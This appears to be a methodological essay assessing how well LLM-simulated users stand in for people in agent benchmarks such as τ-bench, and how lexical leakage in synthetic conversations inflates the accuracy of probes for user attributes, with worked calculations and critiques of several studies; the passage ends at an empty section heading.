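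Each τ-bench task begins with an instruction for the customer. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no keyboard has all the right features, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The tested agent never sees this instruction. It has the shop's policies and tools for looking up and changing orders, and must learn the rest by talking to the customer. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in exactly the expected state, and whether the agent's messages contain all the information the customer had to obtain, such as a price. The benchmark has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks.

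The simulator only reads the instruction and writes messages, so a person can replace it through a chat window while the agent, tools, database and scoring stay the same. Any difference in the success rate beyond chance then comes from replacing the simulator with a person.

Seshadri and colleagues also removed customers' names and remarks about their character, such as being "detail-oriented", from the instructions for both people and simulators. Their comparison therefore leaves out the hand-written personalities that make some simulated customers exaggerate.

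### Eighteen tasks and the calibration gap

In the comparison of simulators mentioned earlier, GPT-4o was the agent on all 115 retail tasks, and its score ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated user to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs that varied by three or four points, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 9-point difference.

To choose tasks for the comparison with people, Seshadri and colleagues had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on every task. They sorted the tasks by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each of the six levels, for a total of 18. Roughly 340 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks with the same agent.

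Participants in the United States succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated success rate for the same 18 tasks averages 50%, because the team chose equal numbers of tasks from each level. The simulator was therefore less than five points too high on average. The 67–76% rates above are not comparable because they cover all the retail tasks.

That small difference hides larger errors that partly cancel. To measure them, Seshadri and colleagues calculate the calibration gap, the average absolute difference between the two success rates over groups of tasks:

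calibration gap = Σ *w*ᵢ × |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

where *h*ᵢ is the success rate with people in group *i*, *s*ᵢ the rate with simulated users, and *w*ᵢ the group's share of the human conversations. (Papers call this expected calibration error, a name borrowed from the study of how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.)

Two of the six groups illustrate the calculation. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 0%, people succeeded 30.8% of the time, a difference of 30.8 points. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, people succeeded 39.0% of the time, a difference of 21.0 points. With equal weights, the calibration gap for these two groups is (30.8 + 21.0) / 2 = 25.9 points. Averaging the signed differences, which partly cancel, would give only 4.9 points. Over all six groups, the gap for participants in the United States was 15.1 points.

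The sorting makes this figure hard to interpret. Tasks in the bottom group have a simulated success rate of 0%, so they can only show that simulation underestimates success, while tasks in the top group, at 100%, can only show that it overestimates. A perfect simulator would produce the same pattern. Suppose the tasks' true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and people behave exactly as the simulator does. A task with *k* successes in five runs then has an expected success rate of (*k* + 1)/7 in new runs, which is 14% for the bottom group, 57% for tasks at 60%, and 86% for the top group. The calibration gap would be about 9 points.

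Sorting may therefore account for much of the 15.1 points. For tasks at 60%, it accounts for only about 3 of the 21 points, but that group has only three tasks. Rerunning the simulator on the 18 tasks after choosing them, and comparing people with the new runs, would have removed the problem.

### Differences between user groups

Seshadri and colleagues also tested whether the simulator simulated some people more accurately than others. In the United States, they recruited white participants who said they mostly speak Standard American English and Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Participants in the other three countries were aged 18 to 34.

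| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – 18 to 34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – 35 to 54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| – 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – 18 to 34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – 35 to 54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| – 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
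| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The average success rate with simulated users, 50%, almost exactly matches the rate for speakers of Standard American English but is more than ten points too high for speakers of AAVE. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, though the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. Because the recruitment tied dialect to race, the study can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the groups.

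The three other countries' success rates did not differ significantly from each other or from those of young Americans. Their calibration gaps are even less certain, because a group of 40 people produced only about 160 conversations, or 27 per difficulty level. A success rate measured on 27 conversations is typically about 8 points off when the true rate is near 50%. Because the gap is calculated without regard to sign, these errors add up instead of cancelling. The difference between Kenya's 15.6 and India's 18.9 could easily be due to chance.

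Changing the simulator's prompt had mixed effects. Adding a local first name and city reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed it for Nigeria. An instruction to limit polite phrases reduced the gap by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

Under the politeness instruction, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, and the team concludes that difficulty depends on the prompt. But with only five runs per task, repeating the original prompt would also have changed the difficulty level of about 11 tasks, if true success rates are spread evenly. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether either instruction works.

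The causes of failure differed more clearly. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures and the user alone for 40%. With people, they blamed the agent alone for 24% and the user alone for 62%. A team that used simulated failures to decide what to fix would focus on the agent's own mistakes and see less of what happens when a customer misunderstands a question or only partly answers it.

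### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with all 165 tasks and 31 simulators. Their agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

Conversations about the same task show how the simulators made it easier. A person returning an air purifier identified themselves with "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences, named the order and the refund method when confirming, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong reservation. The person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised for being unsure and let the agent add three bags to another wrong reservation.

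Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people, so not every difference makes the agent's work easier.

After each conversation, participants answered a survey about the agent. GPT-5.1 then rated the same conversations. Its scores were higher than the participants' by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% on how human the agent seemed, but slightly lower on whether the task had succeeded. An evaluation that uses a model both to play the customer and to fill in the customer's survey can therefore introduce errors at both steps.

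Participants in the survey considered 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as failures to be successes, and a third of those marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some participants were probably mistaken, since a customer who reads "your exchange is complete" can't see the database. But the benchmark may also have marked some conversations wrongly, because it accepts only one final state, and an earlier audit had found faulty tasks and scoring rules in this version. It is still fair to compare people with simulators on the same tasks, but the 63.6% success rate is a poor estimate of how often customers would be satisfied.

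### What the User-Sim Index averages away

To summarise all this, Zhou and colleagues created the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + (100 − calibration gap) + ratings) / 6

The first four compare behaviour. Style covers features such as politeness and message length, information covers how much the user reveals and when, clarification covers questions and expressions of doubt, and reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of plan. For each feature, the team compares the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

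similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, so its similarity score for politeness is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. The last of the six scores is 100 minus the average error in the survey ratings, with the error expressed as a percentage of the rating scale.

To measure the calibration gap, the team grouped tasks by the agent's average success across all 31 simulators. This is better than grouping them by one simulator's five runs, because chance results with a single simulator don't determine a task's group.

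Groups of participants scored 92.7 when compared with each other in the same way, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The index supports the general conclusion that simulators differ from people, but a few rows of the results show that it is a poor way to choose a simulator.

| User | Index | Calibration gap (points) | Style | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.7 | 8.1 | 87.4 | 93.5 |
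| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 11.9 | 45.1 | 87.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 17.2 | 47.3 | 88.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 9.6 | 31.5 | 72.4 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 | 14.0 | 30.8 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 8.1 | 26.4 | 48.9 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the smallest calibration gap of all 31 simulators, as small as the gap between one group of people and another, but it ranked 28th on the index. GPT-5.1 ranked fourth, although its gap was twice as large. A team that used the index to choose among these simulators for estimating a success rate would choose badly. The index is an average, and the reaction score affects it much more than the calibration gap does, because reaction scores range from about 43 to 88 while calibration gaps differ by only a few points between most models.

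The similarity formula uses ratios, so it heavily penalises small differences in rare behaviour. On a subset of tasks, people asked a clarifying question in 0.8% of messages and GPT-5-mini in none, which gives a similarity of zero even though the rates differ by less than one percentage point. The reaction score counts words in all messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake, so a kettle customer who wrote "I'd like a replacement instead" would count as having changed plan.

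Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the behavioural part of the index by damaging a simulator in ten ways, such as replacing the user's goal or making it approve broken work. The index's score did not drop reliably for any of the ten. The index counts polite words and order numbers, so it can't detect a change in the user's goal. Measures from three other evaluation suites detected five or six of the faults, and the team's own suite, which it designed with these faults in mind, detected all ten.

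Asking for the missing behaviour also failed to raise the index in one test. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt telling GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and the share of messages with long dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration gap grew from 18 to 29 points. The test covered only one prompt and one small model, so a better prompt might work.

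### Do lower scores mean a more realistic user?

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments for agents, repeats Naous and colleagues' view that assistants score lower with UserLM-8b because it is more realistic. Zhou and colleagues disagree. The agent did worse with all four of their fine-tuned simulators than with people, and they think this is because the simulators struggled to follow a complicated role.

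The agent's 63.6% success rate with people can settle part of the dispute. A more realistic simulated user should bring the agent's score closer to that rate, so realism can't explain any part of a drop below it. UserLM-8b's messages also had unrealistic features. Some began with the simulated customer offering help as if it were a customer service agent, and the messages contained nearly twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers as people's messages.

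*CUEing User Simulators* reuses 483 of the human conversations from Zhou and colleagues' study, in which the success rate was 61%. The success rate with UserLM-8b differed from this by 39 points, compared with 21 for Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary assistant model of the same size. A language model also sorted the failures by who had caused them. With UserLM-8b, the share attributed to the user differed from the share in the human conversations by 54 points, compared with 14 for Llama. Presumably, many conversations failed because the simulated customer lost track of the task.

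The size of the error depends heavily on the set-up, though. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests, UserLM-8b's average error was at most 14 points, because an average error can't exceed the calibration gap. When the agent caused the failure, its mistakes with UserLM-8b resembled its mistakes with people about as closely as its mistakes with the other simulators did.

On scripted tasks with many details, scores are low mostly because the simulator can't follow its script. These results don't show what low scores mean in casual conversation. UserLM-8b was trained on real users' messages in that kind of conversation, and the user has no list of requirements to remember.

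### Training on people who did the same task

Fine-tuning can bring scores closer to those with people if the training conversations match the test. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a common test of language models. Paid participants answered them with help from a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, and could write anything they liked to it. This produced 7,336 conversations.

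GPT-4o's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than Llama's when the researchers gave the models the questions directly, but only 5 to 9 points higher when people used the models, depending on whether they had first tried the question alone. Participants often left out information or asked a related question instead. The researchers examined over 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always solved by itself. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of these conversations.

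Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the participant, before and after they fine-tuned it on the human conversations about 237 of the questions. They tested it on questions left out of the fine-tuning. The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on individual questions.

| Method | Correlation (GPT-4o / Llama as chatbot) | Average error in points (GPT-4o / Llama) |
|---|---|---|
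| Chatbot answers alone, no user | 0.49 / 0.61 | 20 / 20 |
| Simulated user, only prompted | 0.41 / 0.39 | 19 / 23 |
| Simulated user, fine-tuned | 0.63 / 0.65 | 15 / 17 |

The prompted simulator was no better than having no user. It couldn't reproduce human mistakes, so it predicted perfect accuracy on far too many questions. Fine-tuning reduced this, but the average error per question was still large, at 15 points. The human results are also noisy, since some questions had as few as five answers, but the researchers estimate that correlations could still have reached around 0.9 if noise were the only limit.

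*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) found a similar failure in medical advice, where the stakes are higher. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do. When the models were given the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever other sources they liked. Conversations with simulated patients did not predict this failure.

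In both studies, the problems came from what people told the chatbot and how they interpreted its answers. A simulator that receives the whole question in its prompt and passes it on in an orderly form does not reproduce these problems.

### Profiles and the ranking of assistants

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the most favourable evidence for simulated users. In 909 conversations, 107 paid participants worked with nine assistants on maths problems or on documents such as letters and blog posts, and rated each assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the same users, and another copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

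The researchers divided the conversations for each task into 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They ranked the groups by average human rating and by average simulated rating, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With an ordinary prompt, ρ was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator also had a profile of the particular user. A simulated maths conversation with a profile cost 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for a human one.

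These results are useful to a team that wants to rank assistants, but there are two reasons to expect less in practice. The first is that, for documents, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except the two Phi-3 models, which they rated lower. If the six Phi-3 groups came last in both rankings and the other 21 were in random order, ρ would average about 0.52. Most of the 0.55 without a profile, and a fair part of the 0.70 with one, could therefore come from recognising that two assistants were bad.

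The other problem is that a model wrote each profile from the human conversation with the same assistant that the simulator was supposed to match. If a weak tutor had annoyed the user, the profile might describe someone who gives curt, negative feedback, and the simulated user would then be hard on that tutor too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues included this fault among their ten, and it lowered the agreement between simulated and reference rankings of agents, though only by 0.06. Dou and colleagues avoided the problem when they went on to test 18 assistants by drawing the same set of profiles for every assistant. The 18 included newer assistants, such as GPT-5, for which they had no human ratings.

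A separate study gives some independent support for the approach in *SimulatorArena*. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on sessions from a different kind of work, such as building web apps and games, and the one from *SimulatorArena* produced the most accurate ranking of the agents.

Even with perfect profiles, nobody should expect simulated users to reproduce individual results. In 35% of pairs of participants who tried the same maths problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer.

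### Newer models as simulators

Most of the models in these comparisons are now old, but *CUEing User Simulators* tests two from 2026, GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, against the human success rate of 61%. It compares a plain prompt with three ways of adding a persona: real users' profiles from *RealUserSim*, personas that the PPol method optimised to seem realistic, and the paper's own method, CUE. The table shows how many percentage points the simulated success rate was from the human rate.

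| Model | No persona | *RealUserSim* profile | PPol persona | CUE persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 43 | 45 | 35 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 11 | 22 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 32 | 34 | 12 |

Personas increased the error by more than two points in six of the nine cases, clearly reduced it in one, and changed it by two points or less in the other two. With both newer models, PPol's personas did best on an automatic test of human-like behaviour but gave the worst estimates of the success rate. The test favours PPol, which optimises for the same list of behaviours. With no persona, a judge could nearly always tell the simulated customers from people, but the success rate with GPT 5.4 Mini was still within 9 points of the human rate. For estimating a success rate on τ-bench, it is currently hard to do better than a plain prompt to a capable model.

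The same paper applies its method to the writing tasks from *SimulatorArena*, where a model scores the finished documents from 1 to 10. When GPT 5.4 Mini simulated the user, the document's score differed from the matching human's by 2.2 points on average. Scores for two people who wrote the same document differed by about 0.9 to 1.5 points. With *RealUserSim* profiles the error was 5.8, so the choice of persona had a large effect on these tasks.

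*AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent has to ask the user for missing information, reports more encouraging results. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, its main score was 39.2 when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did. The paper calls the variation between simulators minimal, but a five-point difference would reorder many leaderboards. Its reviewers also read 312 simulated replies and found only four that a person with the same information wouldn't plausibly have given. That is good evidence that the replies make sense, but it is harder to get the same success rate as with people, because a simulated user can answer every question sensibly and still be more patient and better organised than most people.

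GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite are small, cheap models. The largest models of late 2026 may well follow a script more reliably. But in Zhou and colleagues' study, stronger models were not consistently closer to people, so a team can't assume that using a stronger model will reduce the error.

### Are paid participants a fair standard?

A possible objection to these studies is that their participants aren't real users either. A participant who plays a τ-bench customer is following a script, much as the simulator is, and has no actual keyboard to exchange and nothing to lose if the agent makes a mistake.

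Following a script could bias the human success rate in either direction. Participants can misread the script, which probably caused some of the failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on users. A real customer is unlikely to forget that they wanted to exchange a thermostat. On the other hand, the script states the customer's wishes clearly and includes an email address or postcode, while a real customer may be undecided, angry or unable to find the order. Zhou and colleagues also had a language model screen the human conversations and discarded those in which the participant hadn't played the role well, so their 63.6% success rate is for fairly conscientious participants.

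Some studies reduce the problem. Chang and colleagues paid ten cents for each correct answer, and Dou and colleagues let participants choose their maths problem or write about a topic of their own. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues went furthest. In their 351 sessions, 348 people worked on their own projects, writing in 23 languages. But those people can't come back to try each new agent, so the sessions can't show how often a new agent would have succeeded with them.

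The objection weakens findings of agreement more than findings of disagreement. If an agent scores differently with a simulator than with a person given the same script, the simulator has failed to replace a paid participant. Replacing a real customer is harder, so there is little reason to trust the simulator to do that. If the kettle shop's simulated customers and its paid testers both complete 70% of returns, the shop knows it can save money on testers, but it still has to look at a sample of real returns to learn how many succeed.

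## Testing whether the label can be read from the wording

A team can check a simulated success rate by having people do the same tasks. For conversations written to train a probe, the team first needs to test how accurately a simple program can predict the label from the words alone. This test requires no human participants.

Suppose the kettle shop wants a probe that detects elderly customers. A researcher instructs a simulator to play a 70-year-old returning a kettle. The prompt contains little else about the customer, so the simulator mentions the age in its messages, as in "At 70 I can't be doing with faulty appliances". If the researcher forbids stating the age, the simulated customer may mention grandchildren, a pension or arthritis instead. The probe can then succeed by detecting such words, whether or not the assistant's model represents the customer's age.

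Lexical leakage occurs when a conversation's wording contains cues that reveal the label a probe is meant to infer. Real conversations also contain such cues, but usually fewer, because real customers write to get something done, such as having a kettle replaced, while the simulator writes text to fit a given label.

### A dataset written to show its labels

The best-known example is the user-attribute dataset mentioned at the start. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it for *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, which studies whether a chatbot keeps an internal model of its user. They found no suitable collection of real conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and a user of a given age group, gender, education level or socioeconomic status. The instructions for gender included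 "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender", and some versions also suggested that how users refer to themselves or their partner might show their gender.

As a quality check on the data, GPT-4 classified the user's attribute from each conversation. It agreed with the label in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. This suggests that the simulators followed their instructions, but it also measures leakage, since GPT-4 recovered the labels from the text alone.

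Chen and colleagues then gave the conversations to the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. They added the start of a reply after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at its last word. On held-out conversations, the best of these "reading probes" were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. They took these results as evidence that the model represents its user.

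They considered the possibility that the probes were only picking up the text, and replied that accuracy generally rose from the earlier layers to the later ones. This argument is weak because accuracy should rise with depth either way. The probes use the activations at the last word of the added sentence. That word is the same in every conversation, so at the first layer its activations contain essentially nothing about the user. Information about the user can only reach that position through later layers, whether it is just the word "grandchildren" or a judgment about the user's age.

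*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a later post about a small research project, describes probes for Llama-3.2-3B trained on 600 of the same age conversations. The project used the probes to measure how quickly the model adapts when a parent takes over the keyboard from a child. It also found that the message "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" activated the probe for children, and a request for fun things to do during retirement activated the one for older adults. According to the post, ablation experiments confirmed that nouns typical of an age group caused this, but it gives no figures.

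### What word counts can do without the model

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how far the wording alone could explain the accuracies that Chen and colleagues reported. Without using the language model, a program counts the words, pairs of neighbouring words and runs of two to four characters in each conversation, and gives more weight to those that occur in few conversations. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from these weighted counts. Its accuracy on new conversations is the wording floor. If a probe scores no higher than this floor, its accuracy is not evidence that the activations contain anything beyond the information in the counts.

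The table compares the floors with the published probes. The "control probes" are another set that Chen and colleagues trained at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording floor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
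| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |

Every reading probe falls within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. Always guessing the largest group would have been right 25% of the time for age, 50% for gender and 33% for the other two attributes. The classifier was right 92–98% of the time without using the meanings of words like "grandchild" or "pension". It did about as well (91–98%) when Garg gave it only the user's messages, so the cues are in what the simulated users wrote, not just in the assistant's replies.

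Garg also trained the classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those generated by Llama-2-Chat. Accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. The released data has no education conversations from Llama-2-Chat. Garg concludes that the classifier relies partly on the generator's style. For instance, older users simulated by one model might mention grandchildren, while those simulated by the other might mention arthritis.

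That conclusion holds better for some attributes than for others. The 0.92 for gender comes from both generators' conversations together, so the fall to 0.76 reflects both a new generator to learn from and a different set of test conversations. A fairer comparison for the 0.76 is the floor for a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat alone, which was only 0.77 because Llama-2-Chat made gender less obvious. The same comparison gives a fall from 0.93 to 0.88 for age, which could partly be chance, and a clearer fall from 0.97 to 0.90 for socioeconomic status. All three accuracies are still far above guessing after the change of generator. The two models therefore use mostly the same cues when writing as an older or poorer person, and testing on a second generator can't remove cues that both of them use.

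When the floor is low, the method can support a probe. Garg applied it to probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained to tell true statements from false ones. After training on comparisons of numbers, these probes scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations. A word-count classifier trained on the same comparisons scored 0.49 on the translations, no better than guessing, so wording can't explain the probes' success. Chen and colleagues didn't report how their probes scored when trained on one generator and tested on the other, so no such comparison is available for user attributes.

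### The normalised score

An accuracy of 0.94 would be impressive above a floor of 0.50 and is unimpressive above a floor of 0.92. To put probes on one scale, Garg calculates what share of the available room above the floor a probe makes use of:

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the full conversation. A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the word counts, and a score of 1 means that it extracts everything there is. Nobody knows the ceiling for these conversations, so Garg sets it to 1. For gender, the rounded figures give

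(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

and Garg's unrounded figures give 0.27. It would be tempting to conclude that the probe recovers about a quarter of what the word counts miss. But the denominator is so small that the result depends almost entirely on noise. If the floor is really 0.89, the lower end of its interval, the score is 0.05/0.11, or 0.45. If it is 0.94, the upper end, the score is 0. The probe's accuracy is uncertain as well, since 480 test conversations leave a margin of about two points either way. Two points change the score by 0.25 here, but would change it by only 0.04 if the floor were 0.50.

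The score depends just as much on the ceiling. The true ceiling may be below 1, because some of the simulated users may never have revealed their gender, and GPT-4's answers differed from 7% of the labels. If the ceiling were 0.95, the same probe would score 0.02/0.03, or 0.67. For education, where the control probe was four points below the floor, the score is −1.17, which cannot be interpreted as a share. Garg therefore relies on comparing the probe directly with the floor for these attributes, and other researchers should do the same when their floor is above about 0.9.

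### What would count as evidence of a user model

The published accuracies don't establish whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users' attributes. A model that did form an impression of the user would have to rely on the same mentions of grandchildren and pensions that reveal the label. Because the wording makes the label so easy to read, a probe would score about 0.95 whether or not the model formed such an impression.

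Garg suggests testing on data "where the attribute is not cued in the wording". The model receives only the wording, so data with no cues at all would give it nothing to infer the attribute from. The test instead needs cues that a word counter can't learn from the training conversations but that a model with some knowledge of the world could interpret. If a kettle customer writes "the last one was a wedding present in 1974", a person can work out roughly how old the customer is, but a classifier that has only learned to look for mentions of grandchildren can't.

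Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández came close to such a test in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). They objected that the attributes in Chen and colleagues' conversations appear mostly through the generator's stereotypes, which makes it impossible to isolate how stereotypes affect the model. They built 14,000 conversations, assembling the user's messages from templates. In some conversations, the user starts by stating an attribute. In all of them, the user asks about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that are neutral, typical of a group, or typical of a different group from the one stated, as when a man asks about clothing design.

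They trained their probes only on the introductions. The probes' perfect accuracy there is not evidence of a user representation, since the sentence sometimes states the label. The later messages are more informative. When the user had not stated a group and talked about stereotyped items, the probes and a second measure, based on which group the model rated most probable, often pointed to the stereotyped group, especially for gender and race. A word counter trained on sentences like "I am a woman" would not have learned any link between gender and clothing design, so the association presumably came from the language model. For some groups it persisted even when the user had said otherwise. This is better evidence that the model represents the user than an accuracy of 0.98 on conversations that give the label away, although the sentences were stilted templates and results may differ in natural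 conversations. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on explicit cues scored 0.98–0.99 on similar cues but 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations, with the model's own guesses about the user as labels.

### What steering adds

Chen and colleagues had a further argument, which the wording floor doesn't touch. They changed the model's activations and observed what happened to its answers. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. While the model was answering a question, the team added a multiple of that direction:

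new activations = old activations + *N* × direction

They did this in ten of the model's layers, with *N* = 8. For each attribute they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, for example one steered towards "female" and one towards "male", and asked GPT-4 to identify which was which. When they steered with the control probes' directions, GPT-4 was correct for 100% of the questions on age and education, 97% on socioeconomic status and 93% on gender. Guessing would give 50%. In one example, the model's answer before steering included both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After steering towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

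Both answers were to exactly the same question, so leakage into the question can't explain the difference between them. The experiment shows that these directions affect what the model writes, which a probe's accuracy can't show. Accuracy and steering success also rank the probes differently. The reading probes were more accurate for every attribute but steered less well. For gender, their accuracy was 94%, compared with 91% for the other probes, but their steering success was 80%, compared with 93%.

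Leakage can still affect what the directions mean, because the team learned them from the same conversations. If older simulated users keep mentioning pensions and grandchildren, the direction for "older adult" may partly be a direction for those subjects. Adding it would put them into the answer, and GPT-4 would correctly match the answer to an older user. The flights to Hawaii are harder to explain this way, though a direction for cheap travel might account for them. Steering also adds the direction, multiplied by eight, to the model's activations, so it does not show that the model uses the direction in ordinary conversations. The experiment supports the claim that Llama-2-Chat contains directions that change its answers along demographic lines. The claim that the model infers its users' demographics and adjusts its answers accordingly would also require evidence that natural cues move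 the activations in these directions and that this movement changes the answers.

### Why banning the giveaway words is not enough

To prevent leakage, researchers could forbid the simulator to mention the label, or delete the most revealing words afterwards. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested a similar instruction. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", told it not to mention or hint at the word, and had it write a short story. A copy of the model then read two stories with different secret words and had to pick the one written for a given word.

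The secret word never appeared in any story, but five of the seven models still picked the right story 64–79% of the time, where chance is 50%. When the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens. The signal was in the text and did not depend on the same model writing and reading it, since Opus identified the secrets in DeepSeek's stories 87% of the time, more often than DeepSeek did.

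The other two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right 42% and 45% of the time. A result reliably below chance is also a leak, because the reader could beat chance by reversing its answers. Six of the seven models scored well below chance under a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image connected with the secret. GPT-5.4 picked the right story 8.8% of the time, so the opposite choice would have been right 91% of the time. Opus, for example, wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour when it was hiding "patience".

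This is a bigger problem for probes than for secrets. An inverted signal fooled Holtzman and West's readers because they had no examples to learn from. A probe trains on labelled conversations, so it can learn equally well whether elderly users mention grandchildren unusually often or unusually rarely.

Larger models also leaked more. Llama models with three and eight billion parameters leaked nothing, while readers identified the 70-billion-parameter version's secrets 84% of the time. A team that switches to a more capable simulator may therefore get more leakage along with better prose. Leakage also depends on how long the text is and how much freedom the model has in writing it. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because the models told the same few jokes whatever the secret was (Opus used one about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words). A two-line complaint about a kettle probably leaves less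 room for leakage than a story does, but a long conversation about a customer's summer plans leaves plenty of room.

*Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named the underlying tendency semantic leakage, in which words in a prompt influence parts of the output that they are irrelevant to. In one example, GPT-4o completed a statement about the favourite food of a man who likes koalas with "eucalyptus leaves".

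Models leak even when the detail belongs to someone else, so an overly neat picture of the man can't be the whole explanation. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this by making Henry the one who likes koalas and asking about Michael's favourite food. All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than before. Models also guessed more often that a person was a woman when the person merely walked past a place like a cosmetics store. Across all the concepts tested, a thing's presence in the scene had 73% of the effect of the person engaging with it. So if a researcher tries to keep a customer's age out of the profile by making the grandchildren a neighbour's, the simulated customer may still write like a grandparent.

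Exaggerated cues also distort studies that don't use probes, such as tests of whether assistants treat groups of users differently. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to a model, including past conversations by real people and by simulated users. The most explicit cues produced larger differences between groups than subtler ones. The paper also cites a finding that personas written by language models contain excessive racial markers. A study that relies on such personas could report a larger bias than real users encounter.

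### A procedure for testing the labels

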